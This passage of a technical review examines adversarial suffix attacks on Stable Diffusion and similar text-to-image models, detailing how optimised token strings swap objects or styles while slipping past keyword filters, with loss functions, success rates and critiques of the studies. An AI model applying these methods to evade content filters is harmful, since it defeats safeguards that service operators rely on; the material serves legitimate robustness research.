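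This combines the advantages of Zhuang and colleagues' genetic algorithm, which scores only real strings, and their gradient-based search. In a later attack that also works through embeddings, Du, Liu and Zhou (2025) optimise a text embedding and then invert it (*Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*).

Yang and colleagues limited MMP-Attack's vocabulary to tokens that end a word, so that the tokens wouldn't run together into invented words. They also removed the 20 tokens nearest to the target, including the target itself, to imitate a service that blocks sensitive words. They measured nearness by the cosine similarity between rows of the token table, before the encoder processes any context.

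That measure of meaning gives strange results. The 20 tokens removed for "car" include "vehicle", "sedan" and "suv", but also "dog", "phone" and "i", while "Buick", "coupe" and "automotive" remained available. A person listing forbidden car words would not ban "phone" and allow "automotive", so this is a weak imitation of a real filter.

The search also needs a starting point. By default, all four positions start with the token nearest to the target among those that remain, which is often a near-synonym. Yang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on version 1.4:

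| Starting point | Original gone | Target present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text token | 82.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| Random tokens | 84.1% | 82.0% | 74.4% |
| Near-synonym | 92.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% |

They think the end-of-text token is a weak starting point because it is missing from the reduced vocabulary, so the first replacement jumps to a distant word, where the gradient is a poor guide for the free vector. This is plausible, but starting from random tokens avoids the jump and gains only 2.1 percentage points. Starting near the target adds another 7.4 points, so a good first guess seems to matter more than avoiding the jump.

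### Twenty pairs of objects

Yang and colleagues chose five objects from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs: car, dog, person, bird and knife. They paired each object, as the original, with each of the other four as the target, which gives 20 ordered pairs. They searched for one suffix per pair and generated 100 images with it, for a total of 2,000 images per method and model.

A pretrained Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture, then scanned every image. An attack counted as successful only if the network detected the target but not the original.

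Yang and colleagues achieved a joint success rate of 81.8 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 86.4 per cent on version 2.1. They ran the version 2.1 search with that model's own CLIP encoder, so the higher figure does not measure transfer between models.

| Method | Original gone, 1.4 | Target present, 1.4 | Both, 1.4 | Both, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Four random tokens | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
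| QF-Attack, adapted | 19.7% | 27.4% | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion, adapted | – | – | 43.2% | 29.9% |
| MMP-Attack | 92.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 86.4% |

We can calculate from these figures how MMP-Attack failed on version 1.4. In 10.2 per cent of the images it removed the original object without adding the target, 5.4 per cent showed both objects, and 2.6 per cent showed only the original. The adapted QF-Attack added the target to 27.4 per cent of the images, but the original remained in almost half of those.

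The detector is a better measure than CLIP would be, because the search has already optimised a CLIP score. It also makes few mistakes on ordinary images. It missed the original object in 1.6 per cent of the images generated without a suffix by version 1.4, and in 5.0 per cent of those by version 2.1. It could still be less reliable on attacked images, for example if it fails to recognise a distorted car. Yang and colleagues also used BLIP, another network that scores how well images and captions match. Its average score for the target caption rose from 0.014 to 0.414 on version 1.4.

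As in the QF-Attack experiments, images share strings, so each success rate is based on only 20 separate searches, all for the same five objects. All the success rates come from Yang and colleagues' own tests.

The baselines were at a disadvantage because they were designed for other goals. Yang and colleagues adapted QF-Attack by setting its genetic algorithm to approach "a photo of" the target. However, they gave it more resources, with 500 rounds of 20 candidates instead of 50 rounds, and 32 characters instead of five. *Cheating Suffix* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), another version of the paper, also reports results for the original five characters, which succeeded in 13.0 per cent of images on version 1.4 and 1.1 per cent on version 2.1.

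MMA-Diffusion was originally designed to produce images that safety measures are meant to stop. It uses gradients to shortlist token swaps. Yang and colleagues redirected it towards the same caption and ran it for 1,000 steps, which took about twice as long as MMP-Attack.

Both adapted baselines target only the caption, so comparing them with MMP-Attack helps show how much the image target contributes. MMA-Diffusion also uses gradients, yet it succeeded about half as often as MMP-Attack on version 1.4, which suggests that the image target helps a lot. But the two methods also search differently, and the cleanest test would be to run MMP-Attack with the caption as its only target. Yang and colleagues tried weights only up to 1, at which the image still influences the search. The two baselines succeeded 14.2 and 43.2 per cent of the time, so results can vary widely even when the target is the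 same caption.

### The words that the search finds

Many of the suffixes name the target in another way. All eight suffixes aimed at a car, four for each version of Stable Diffusion, include a word such as "buick", "coupe", "oldsmobile" or "automotive". All eight aimed at a dog include "mutt", "chihuahua" or some form of "terrier". Yang and colleagues call their strings "cheating suffixes" partly for this reason.

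A prompt containing "chihuahua" would be expected to produce a dog, but the knife's disappearance needs explaining because the prompt still asks for one. Yang and colleagues state that adding the target's own name to the prompt does not work, but they give no success rate. Four random tokens are too weak a control. A more informative control would add four ordinary words for the target, such as four dog breeds chosen by a person, and count how often the original object vanishes. This would separate the effect of the search from the effect of mentioning dogs four times.

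The suffix that turns a car into a bird on version 1.4 is less obvious. It consists of the tokens "rwby", "migration", "reed" and "mone". When Yang and colleagues added any one of these tokens alone to "a photo of car", the image still showed a car, but when they added all four, it showed a bird.

At least two of the four tokens, "migrant" and "reed", have some connection to birds, although the paper describes all four as unrelated. Birds migrate, and several species have "reed" in their names, such as the reed warbler. Both words also appear in other suffixes that the search found for birds. Each token may pull the image slightly towards a bird, so that the four together are strong enough without any special interaction between the words. For example, if the car had a pull of 1 and each token had a pull of 0.3 towards the bird, one token would be too weak, but four would have a combined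 pull of 1.2, which is more than the car's.

The tokens may also interact, because under causal attention each added token changes the vectors of the ones after it. The evidence isn't enough to choose between the two explanations. Yang and colleagues show one image for each single token and four for the complete suffix, but none for the six pairs or four triples, so two or three of the tokens might be enough.

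A filter that checks each word against a list would have to ban "migration" and "reed" to stop this suffix, and would then block many innocent requests.

### Other prompts and other models

If a suffix works mostly by making the model generate the target, it should also work on prompts that the search never used. Yang and colleagues tested this universality by adding each of the 20 suffixes for version 1.4 to prompts for the three remaining objects. A suffix optimised to turn a dog into a person, for example, was tested on prompts for a car, a bird and a knife.

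| Target | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 34.0% | 66.0% | 50% |
| Person | 63.0% | 99.0% | 76% |
| Bird | 54.7% | 93.3% | 75% |
| Dog | 41.3% | 86.3% | 60% |
| Knife | 68.0% | 89.7% | 82% |

The 20 suffixes averaged 68.5 per cent on the other objects, 13.3 points below their average on the prompts Yang and colleagues optimised them for, so they kept most of their effect. The dog-to-person suffix had the highest rate, 99.0 per cent. The car-to-bird suffix had the lowest rate of the four bird suffixes, 54.7 per cent.

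This is universality in a narrow sense, since every prompt is "a photo of" followed by a one-word object name, with no scene that could compete with the suffix. Longer prompts may well be more resistant. When Xia and colleagues attacked long prompts, searching for the last three characters instead of using fixed ones lowered the CLIP score only from 0.257 to 0.253. Their attack is different and also edits the prompt itself, so MMP-Attack could do better on long prompts, but results on one-word subjects don't show whether it would.

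Yang and colleagues also tested transfer between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, which have different CLIP encoders. Suffixes optimised on version 1.4 succeeded in 50.4 per cent of images on version 2.1, and those optimised on version 2.1 succeeded in 66.8 per cent on version 1.4. Both rates are well below those for suffixes optimised on the model under attack, but higher than those of the baselines, which had access to that model's encoder.

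The difference between the two directions may come from the vocabulary. The suffixes for version 2.1 contain more plain names, such as "hummingbird", "finch" and "tern" for birds, which any encoder trained on captions has probably learned. The less obvious combinations from version 1.4 may depend more on the details of one encoder. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and they give only average transfer rates, so we can't check whether the plain names transferred better.

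They also tried suffixes from version 1.4 on two commercial services, DALL-E 3 and Imagine Art. They show two successes on DALL-E 3, one turning a person into a bird and the other a knife into a dog, and a larger set of sample images from Imagine Art. These examples show that the suffixes can transfer, but the success rate is unknown because they don't report how many attempts they made on either service.

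The DALL-E 3 examples are also hard to interpret because the service rewrites each prompt before it generates an image. Yang and colleagues see this as an extra obstacle for the attack, but it could also help the attack succeed. The knife-to-dog suffix includes the words "terriers" and "portrait". Given a prompt that mentions a knife, terriers and a portrait, a language model might rewrite it as a request for a picture of a dog and leave out the knife before the image model receives the prompt.

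## Steering towards a chosen object or style with reference images

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, guided their search with ten reference pictures and no caption, whereas Yang and colleagues used one picture and a caption. They attacked full sentences, such as "A carton rests quietly on the kitchen shelf", and not just "a photo of" an object. They also tried to change an image's style, for instance to an oil painting, while keeping the object in it.

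### Three conditions for success

The attacker starts with a prompt x that has nothing to do with the target category t and looks for an altered prompt x′ with

C(image from x′) = t,  Q(x′, t) = 0,  Sim(x, x′) ≥ ξ

C is an image classifier, which must label the generated image as the target. Q is a keyword detector, which must find no words related to the target in the prompt. Sim measures how similar the two prompts are, and ξ is the lowest similarity allowed.

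None of these conditions requires the original object to disappear. Zhang and colleagues classified images with CLIP, which compares the image with a caption for each possible label and picks the closest. An image of a carton next to a rooster would count as a success if "rooster" matched best. Yang and colleagues also required the original object to be gone.

Zhang and colleagues keep the two prompts similar without calculating Sim during the search. They let the search change either a few added tokens or only words other than nouns.

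The attacker needs CLIP's text and image encoders but no access to the image generator's internals, so Zhang and colleagues call the attack grey-box, though their later survey lists it as white-box. They use Stable Diffusion to make the ten reference pictures from "a photo of" the target, but they don't run it during the search, so the attack is query-free. Ten photographs from elsewhere would presumably work too.

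### Ten pictures as a single target

Let v be CLIP's condensed vector for the altered prompt and r₁ to r₁₀ the image embeddings of the reference pictures. The search minimises the matching loss:

matching loss = average over the ten pictures of (1 − cos(v, rᵤ))

Using several pictures helps separate the target from whatever else is in each picture. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for "rooster" and one for the background, and there are two reference pictures with opposite backgrounds, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). A prompt at (0.8, 0.6) matches the first picture perfectly but has a similarity of only 0.28 with the second, so its loss is 0.36. A prompt at (1, 0), which represents only the rooster, has a similarity of 0.8 with both pictures and a loss of 0.20, so the search favors it.

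With ten pictures, minimising the loss turns v towards the average of the ten picture vectors, each first scaled to length 1. Zhang and colleagues don't compare using ten pictures with using one, so how much the averaging helps in practice is unknown.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) had already used this loss to help people find a short prompt that reproduces a picture they like, or the style that several pictures share. It also used the same straight-through projection as MMP-Attack to keep the search on real tokens. Zhang and colleagues call the real token vectors that stand in for the free ones the "proxy embedding".

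Projection produces text that somebody can type, and it also brings the generated images closer to the reference images. For comparison, Wen and colleagues optimised eight free vectors without projection and passed them to Stable Diffusion 2, which uses the same text encoder as their search. On pictures from LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, the generated images had an average similarity of 0.408 to the originals, compared with 0.697 for eight real tokens. They measured similarity with a larger CLIP model not used in the search. Free vectors can probably score well on CLIP's condensed vector in ways that do little to guide the image generator, and restricting the search to real tokens rules out many of those solutions.

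### Adding words or replacing them

Zhang and colleagues restrict the vocabulary before they search. They remove non-English tokens and all tokens that make up the ten words nearest to the target in Word2Vec, a model that places words used in similar contexts close together.

The search can use the remaining tokens in two ways. Suffix addition puts new tokens after the prompt, five by default. Word substitution keeps the nouns and replaces verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs. These examples from the paper each change one word:

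| Original prompt | Target | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A slot is placed carefully somewhere secure | Pizza | A slot is placed carefully somewhere secure pepperoni |
| A cannon rests stoically on the historic battleground | Pizza | A cannon rests stoically pepperoni the historic battleground |
| A carton rests quietly on the kitchen shelf | Rooster | A carton pollo quietly on the kitchen shelf |

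Replacing "rests" with "pollo" changes every vector after "carton", including those for "kitchen" and "shelf", whereas a suffix can't change the vectors of the original words. The replacement also removes a word that described the original scene.

### How many strings work, and how often

Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 100 sentences of up to 12 words, each about a different object, and paired each sentence with ten targets: rooster, toucan, mushroom, pizza, tractor, warplane, panda, peony, vampire and zombie. For each of the 1,000 pairs, they searched for a string and generated ten images with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

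| Method | acc-10 | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Five-token suffix | 0.351 | 0.179 |
| Word substitution | 0.448 | 0.257 |

Two earlier attacks, ATM and RIATIG, reached an acc-10 of at most 0.048 under the same constraints, although ATM was not designed for targeted attacks.

Zhang and colleagues define acc-K as the rate at which the first K images "are correctly classified as the targeted category". The wording is ambiguous, but the only reading that fits the results is that a pair counts if at least one of its first K images shows the target. If acc-10 were the share of correct images among the ten, it would equal the average, but it is about twice as high. If all K images had to be correct, acc-10 would be lower than the average and acc-K would fall as K grows, but the suffix result rises from 0.298 for five images to 0.351 for ten.

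On this reading, the suffix attack worked at least once for 351 of the 1,000 pairs. The average of 0.179 corresponds to 1,790 successful images out of 10,000, all of which must come from those 351 pairs. That is an average of 5.1 in ten per pair. The same calculation gives 5.7 in ten for word substitution.

Some of the successful strings work in most images and others only occasionally, depending on the random noise that the image starts from. If every one of them had a 51 per cent chance of success with each image, only about ten of the 351 pairs would fail five times in a row before their first success, but the difference between the two acc-K figures shows that 53 did.

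The number of added tokens gives an attacker some control over the strength of the attack:

| Added tokens | acc-10 | Average | Successful images in ten, where the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 0.056 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.110 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.303 | 0.149 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.351 | 0.179 | 5.1 |

Longer suffixes work for more pairs and more reliably. The second and third tokens each add almost ten percentage points to acc-10, while the fifth adds about five. Zhang and colleagues stopped at five to keep the prompt close to the original, so the table doesn't show where the gains end. When Wen and colleagues optimised whole prompts, longer prompts always achieved a lower loss in the search, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated images resembled the original picture less.

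The search's score is an imperfect predictor of success. Suffixes brought the prompt closer to the reference pictures than substitutions did, with an average similarity of 0.318 against 0.282, yet substitutions succeeded more often. This is likely because a suffix can move the condensed vector a long way while leaving the description of the carton on its shelf intact for the image generator.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced one type of word at a time. Replacing only prepositions gave an acc-10 of 0.073, only adjectives and adverbs 0.083, and only verbs 0.147. They conclude that verbs are pivotal to a prompt's meaning. But the number of replaced words may explain the result just as well. Several of the published prompts have two-word verbs, such as "is docked" in a sentence about an aircraft carrier, and the search replaced both words with new tokens. Two tokens at the end of the prompt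 gave 0.146, almost the same as for verbs. A fair test of word types would replace the same number of words each time.

The classifier makes all of these figures somewhat uncertain. CLIP guided the search, and a CLIP model also classified the results, so the two could share errors. Yang and colleagues used an object detector instead.

### Changing the style without losing the object

For the style attack, the reference images show various objects in one style, such as watercolour. The matching loss pulls the prompt towards that style but does not preserve the original object, so Zhang and colleagues add a second loss that penalises changes to the part of the embedding that represents the object.

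To find that part, they write variants of the prompt with other objects in it. For "A dalmatian is playfully chasing a ball in the park", they replace "dalmatian" with "ladybug", "white wolf" and so on. They subtract each variant's embedding from the original's and keep only the signs of the differences:

mask for dimension j = 1 if the signs for all variants add up to more than 9, otherwise 0

With ten variants, a dimension has to be higher for the dalmatian than for every other object. With twenty, it has to be higher than for at least fifteen of them, assuming no ties.

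Zhuang and colleagues used a similar vote to choose which dimensions to erase, whereas here the mask marks those to keep. Swapping one object for another keeps the wording and length nearly the same, so a dimension that only responds to sentence length is less likely to pass the vote than in their version. Because the new formula takes no absolute value, the mask leaves out a dimension that always falls when the dalmatian appears, even though it carries as much information about the dalmatian as one that always rises.

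Let c be the embedding of the original prompt, v the embedding of the altered one, m the mask and d the number of dimensions. The extra loss is the mean squared difference inside the mask:

preservation loss = ‖m ⊙ c − m ⊙ v‖² / d

The search minimises the sum of the two losses. For example, let c be (0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1), with the first two numbers in the mask. Candidate A keeps those two numbers and has a matching loss of 0.78. Candidate B changes both to zero and has a matching loss of 0.75. B's preservation loss is (0.16 + 0.04)/4 = 0.05, which brings its total to 0.80, so the search selects A, whereas it would select B using the matching loss alone.

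Zhang and colleagues tested four styles on the same 100 prompts. They used one classifier for the style and another to check whether the original object was still there.

| Method | Style, acc-10 | Style, average | Object preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.175 | 0.037 | 0.932 |
| Suffix, both losses | 0.283 | 0.105 | 0.878 |
| Suffix, matching loss only | 0.665 | 0.393 | 0.714 |
| Substitution, both losses | 0.298 | 0.106 | 0.857 |
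| Substitution, matching loss only | 0.545 | 0.301 | 0.684 |

Dropping the preservation loss raises the acc-10 of suffixes from 0.283 to 0.665 but lowers the share of images that keep the object from 0.878 to 0.714. With both losses the attack is fairly weak, since the original prompts already produce the target style at least once for 17.5 per cent of pairs, and ATM reaches 24.0 per cent with a suffix.

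The stated goal is an image with both the new style and the old object, but the table reports style and object separately. With both losses, 10.5 per cent of the suffix images have the target style, so at most 10.5 per cent can meet this goal. With the matching loss only, 39.3 per cent have the style and 28.6 per cent have lost the object, so at least 10.7 per cent (39.3 minus 28.6) must meet it. The preservation loss therefore can't have increased the share of suffix images that meet the goal, and it probably reduced it a lot. If style and object were independent, about 9 per cent would meet the goal with the preservation loss and about 28 per cent without it.

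The loss can still be useful because it keeps the object in more images overall, and an attacker might want failed attempts to look like ordinary results. A smaller weight on the loss might also work better. Zhang and colleagues report results only with the full loss or without it, so the best balance between the two goals is unknown. For substitutions, the limits overlap, so the published rates don't show which version meets the full goal more often.

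### Why some strings work

Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations, based on the words, the text encoder and the image generator. They first argue that foreign words, abbreviations and indirect associations can stand in for the forbidden name. For example, "pollo" is Spanish for chicken, "spitfire" suggests the British fighter aircraft, "deere" is part of the name of a tractor manufacturer, and "pizz" can be short for pizza.

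The evidence consists of selected examples, and many of the words in them are easy to connect to the target. The published strings include "pepperoni" and "mozzarella" for pizza, "dracula" for a vampire and "drawing" for a sketch. They pass the keyword detector because its list has only the ten words nearest to the target. A person or a longer list would catch most of them. The strings are also noticeably ungrammatical. According to the later survey, grammar detectors can catch the prompts from nearly all targeted attacks, except those that use a language model to write fluent sentences.

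For the text encoder, Zhang and colleagues propose that an attack is more likely to succeed when the whole prompt agrees with the target. They used CLIP to classify each altered prompt and selected those it assigned to the target category. These prompts had an average acc-10 of 0.669 over suffixes of one to five tokens, compared with 0.218 for all prompts.

| Added tokens | acc-10 of the prompts that CLIP assigns to the target | Largest possible share of such prompts |
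|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.570 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.732 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.703 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.743 | 47% |

This is good evidence that the condensed vector helps to predict the image. It also suggests why longer suffixes work better. With one token, at most 8 per cent of all prompts agreed with the target, because their share times their success rate of 0.600 can't exceed the overall rate of 0.048. With five tokens, the limit is 47 per cent. The success rate among the agreeing prompts rises much less, from 0.600 to 0.743, so a longer suffix may help mainly by making agreement possible. But agreement is not enough, because even with five tokens, about a quarter of the agreeing prompts never produced the target in ten images.

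The explanation for the image generator concerns attention maps. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes how the cross-attention layers produce a map for each text token, showing how much weight each location in the image gives to that token. For all the successful prompts with one added token, Zhang and colleagues manually inspected the map from the first block of the denoising network at the first step. They could recognise the category of the final image from this map in 83.6 per cent of cases. They conclude that the target is more likely to appear in the image when its outline is visible in the first map.

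To support that conclusion, the 83.6 per cent figure needs to be compared with how often the outline is visible for failed prompts. An acc-10 of 0.048 implies roughly 50 successful prompts and 950 failures in the object attack. If the outline were visible for 30 per cent of the failures, about 285 failed prompts would have a visible outline, against only about 40 successful ones. A prompt with a visible outline would then have a 12 per cent chance of success. That is still higher than the overall rate of 4.8 per cent, but the outline would be a much weaker sign of success than 83.6 per cent implies. If it were visible for 83.6 per cent of the failures too, it would be no help in predicting success. The people who judged the maps may also have known which object to look for.

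Other research makes an early decision plausible, though not necessarily in the first step. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* compared attention maps with finished images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the outlines in the two converge quickly in the early steps. In one example, the objects are recognisable in the maps after about ten of 50 steps. The prompt has most of its influence during this period, and removing it from the later steps hardly changes the image. *D-Fusion* (2025), however, reports that the early maps don't yet locate objects accurately, because the layout is still forming.

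In the first step, the image is pure noise, so any outline in the map has to come from how the prompt's vectors respond to that particular noise. This would fit the finding that a working string succeeds in only about half of its images. One test would be to generate images from one string with many seeds and have people who don't know the target or the results judge the first maps. If the outline appears much more often for the seeds that produce the target, the explanation holds.

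## Swapping one word's meaning, and why direction and word type matter

Shahgir and colleagues tested whether entity swapping, an attack that turns one object into another, also works in reverse. They took pairs of sentences that differ by one noun, such as "a swan swimming in a lake" and "a horse swimming in a lake", and searched for a suffix that, when added to the first sentence, makes the model generate the scene in the second. Then they swapped the two sentences and searched again.

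The researchers wrote 50 pairs of sentences by hand, which gives 100 tasks when each pair is run in both directions. They also generated 1,000 tasks automatically by having a language model replace the first noun in COCO captions. The automatic set is less clean. For example, one pair contrasts a herd of zebras with "images of zebras", which look the same in a picture. Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1.

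### A pull towards one sentence and a push away from another

Let s be the source sentence, t the target sentence, and H(x) the text embedding of a prompt x, with all 77 vectors joined into one long list. The search adds five tokens to the source sentence and looks for the prompt x with the highest value of

score(x) = wₜ · cos(H(x), H(t)) − wₛ · cos(H(x), H(s))

Both weights are 1 in the main experiments. Suppose candidate A has a similarity of 0.90 with the target and 0.95 with the source, while candidate B has 0.80 and 0.75. A search based only on similarity to the target would select A, even though A is closer to the source. The two-sided score is −0.05 for A and 0.05 for B, so a search using that score selects B.

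With equal weights, the score also has a simple geometric meaning. If x̂, t̂ and ŝ are the three embeddings scaled to length 1, then

score = x̂ · t̂ − x̂ · ŝ = x̂ · (t̂ − ŝ)

The search therefore pushes the prompt in the direction from the source sentence to the target sentence. Anything the two embeddings have in common cancels out, so the score does not reward keeping the lake, which appears in both sentences. For example, suppose the target embedding t̂ is (0.8, 0.6) and the source embedding ŝ is (0.6, 0.8). The target sentence itself scores 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, while the vector (0.71, −0.71) scores 0.28, even though its similarity with the target is only 0.14.

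Five real tokens can't move the embedding that freely. The causal mask helps keep the scene by fixing the eight vectors up to the full stop, but one of those is the vector for "swan", so the five tokens can turn the swan into a horse only by changing the other 69.

Setting wₜ to 0 removes the pull toward the target and makes the attack untargeted. With this setting and a vocabulary of single characters, Shahgir and colleagues reproduced the effect of QF-Attack, for example by removing the young man from the image for "a snake and a young man". Single characters were not enough for a targeted attack, such as turning the flower under a bee into a leaf. They suspect that characters can disturb the embedding but can't add the information a new object requires.

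### One token or several per step

The search adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, Zou and colleagues' method for attacking language models. It represents the token in each suffix position as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all others are 0. The gradient of the score with respect to this list gives each token a number. If "pony" has 0.30 and the current token has 0.02, the estimated gain from replacing the current token with "pony" is 0.28. One backward pass through the text encoder gives these estimates for the whole vocabulary at all five positions.

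As in MMP-Attack, gradient estimates are inaccurate for distant tokens, so the algorithm uses the estimates only to shortlist tokens for each position. At each step, it builds 512 candidate prompts from the shortlists, computes their real scores and continues from the best one. Over 100 steps, it scores 51,200 prompts.

Shahgir and colleagues compared two ways of building candidate prompts. In single-token perturbation, each candidate differs from the current prompt by one token. Multiple-token perturbation starts by replacing all five tokens, and the chance of replacing each token then falls steadily to 25 per cent over the first three-quarters of the run. After that, candidates change an average of 1.25 tokens, and about 24 per cent of them change none.

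The multiple-token version succeeded in 26.4 per cent of 1,000 attacks and the single-token version in 24.4 per cent, a difference of 20 attacks. If the attacks were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 30 per cent of such comparisons. In the first version of the paper, Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge that single-token perturbation might catch up with more computation.

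The single-token version may also have been at a disadvantage because it had fewer distinct candidates to test. The paper uses k for both the suffix length and the number of shortlisted tokens per position, and sets k to 5. If the shortlists had only five tokens each, there were only 25 possible single-token swaps, so most of the 512 candidates were duplicates. Replacing all five tokens at once would allow 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations.

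### How much CLIP knows about word order

Shahgir and colleagues attribute the advantage of changing several tokens to CLIP's resemblance to a bag-of-words model. If the tokens hardly affect each other, changes that look promising separately should also work together.

However, a model can ignore word order without treating words independently. It could give "reed migration" and "migration reed" the same embedding and still respond to the combination in a way that couldn't be predicted from either word alone.

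The evidence on word order is also less clear than the name "bag of words" implies. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, first confirmed that CLIP struggles to match attributes to objects. Given an image of two objects, CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". It chose correctly 50 to 56 per cent of the time on three datasets, where guessing would give 50.

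Koishigarina and colleagues then tested whether the text embeddings alone record which colour belongs to which object. For each object, they trained a simple linear classifier to read the object's colour from the embedding of a sentence about two objects. On one dataset with eight colours, the classifiers were almost always right about combinations not seen in training, whereas guessing would be right 12 per cent of the time. This result is a little less impressive because similar classifiers still reached 85 per cent on the text embeddings of an encoder trained to recognise the colours without linking them to objects. They conclude that CLIP's text embeddings do record which colour belongs to which object, and that this information gets lost when CLIP compares text with images.

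Entity swapping compares text only with text, so that weakness doesn't affect its score. The causal mask also makes the vectors depend on token order. Shuffling the tokens of successful suffixes and counting how many still work would be a direct test. Changing several tokens at once may help simply because larger jumps can take any search past a point where no single change improves the score.

### Easy in one direction, hard in the other

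Shahgir and colleagues ran the search ten times for each task and generated five images with each suffix. A suffix counted as a success if at least three of the images matched the target sentence and not the source. These examples show how much the direction can matter:

| Sentence | First noun to second | Second noun to first | Baseline difference, first to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swan / horse swimming in a lake | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | – |
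| A turtle / fish swimming in an aquarium | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | +0.05 |
| A robot / human dancing in the rain | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +0.1 |
| A plane / hot air balloon in the sky at sunset | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | −0.1 |
| A cabin / backpack on a mountain | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | −0.08 |
| A man / woman reading a book in a library | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | – |
| A dragon / knight and a treasure chest | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |

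The last column gives one of the possible predictors that the paper examines.

The split between the swan and the horse is unlikely to be luck. If both directions were equally easy, nine successes in 20 attempts would all fall on the same side only about once in 8,400 cases. A split this extreme would be unlikely to occur by chance even once among 50 pairs. The ten failed attempts at a horse may still have produced some horses, because a suffix that produced a horse in two of its five images counted as a failure.

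### Looking for the cause

Shahgir and colleagues first expected that natural sentences would make easier targets. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to a sentence's words. If every word had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. Turning the fish in the aquarium into a turtle is easier than the reverse, even though the turtle sentence has a perplexity of 242 and the fish sentence only 93. Across the 100 hand-written tasks, the difference in perplexity had almost no correlation with the success rate (0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one).

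The model's ability to draw the target was a better predictor of attack success. Shahgir and colleagues generated 64 images from each target sentence without any suffix and counted how many matched it. This "base success rate" has a correlation of 0.28 with attack success. It is low even for some simple scenes, such as a dragon guarding a treasure.

The other useful predictor is what the model draws by default when the noun is missing. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the noun with a padding token, so that the prompt read "a [blank] swimming in an aquarium". Stable Diffusion tends to fill this gap with a turtle. They expected targets closer to this default to be easier to reach, and they measured closeness with the text encoder. If b is the sentence with the blank, their "baseline distance difference" is

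Δ₂ = cos(H(t), H(b)) − cos(H(s), H(b))

The printed formula for Δ₂ appears to have the wrong sign. It makes Δ₂ positive when the target is more similar to the default than the source is, so attacks should be easy when it is positive. The paper instead reports a correlation of −0.39 between Δ₂ and success, with an average success rate of 40 per cent for negative values and 12 per cent for positive ones.

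The aquarium pair suggests what went wrong. When the source is the turtle and the target is the fish, the default is closer to the source, so the printed formula should give a negative number. The paper lists +0.05. If "cos" stood for cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, the formula would become

Δ₂ = cos(H(s), H(b)) − cos(H(t), H(b))

This version gives a positive number for a source near the default, and it fits the intuition, the measure's name and the reported correlation. The paper's first version and the one published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) have the same formula, and the first specifies cosine similarity. Alternatively, the formula may be right, and the text encoder may place the blank closer to the fish even though the image generator draws a turtle. The encoder is public, so anyone could check this by computing the two similarities for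 this pair.

The more likely reading is that a negative value means the default is closer to the target. Combining this value with the base success rate gives four groups, with the number of tasks in each shown in brackets. Here, "reliably" means that at least 90 per cent of the 64 images match the target.

| Target without an attack | Δ₂ | Hand-written, version 2.1 | Hand-written, version 1.4 | COCO captions, version 2.1 |
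|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn reliably | Negative | 60.0% (27) | 55.3% (19) | 34.9% (239) |
| Drawn reliably | Positive | 17.1% (31) | 25.0% (24) | 21.3% (226) |
| Drawn less reliably | Negative | 17.4% (23) | 11.9% (31) | 12.9% (260) |
| Drawn less reliably | Positive | 4.7% (19) | 6.2% (26) | 8.7% (274) |

The pattern holds for two versions of Stable Diffusion with different text encoders. It also holds in the larger set, though the gap there is smaller, which Shahgir and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of the automatic pairs.

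Whether the model reliably draws the target seems to predict success more consistently than the default does. On the hand-written tasks for version 2.1, success averages 37 per cent for reliably drawn targets and 12 per cent for the others, and the gap for the default is almost the same. On the COCO tasks, the gap is larger for reliable drawing (28 versus 11 per cent) than for the default (23 versus 14 per cent).

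Neither predictor explains much of the variation in success between tasks. The correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15 per cent of it, and the correlation of 0.28 for about 8 per cent. Even in the most favourable group, 40 per cent of the attacks failed. Shahgir and colleagues also don't know why the default in an aquarium is a turtle, when fish are probably more common in the training images.

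### From nouns to adverbs

Some adjectives were hard to change in these experiments. Every attempt to turn a red car blue failed, and turning a white swan black was also difficult. Other adjectives were easier to change. The attack worked in at least one direction between a roaring lion and a sleeping lion.

Shahariar, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed this up at the same university in *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech*. For each of six word types, they took 20 COCO captions and wrote five targets per caption by changing one word, which gave 600 pairs. They attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the multiple-token search, but used ten added tokens instead of five and shortlisted 256 tokens per position. They tested one setting where the suffix could contain the target word and another where they barred the word and all its substrings.

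| Word type | Example of a swap | Success, any token allowed | Success, target word barred |
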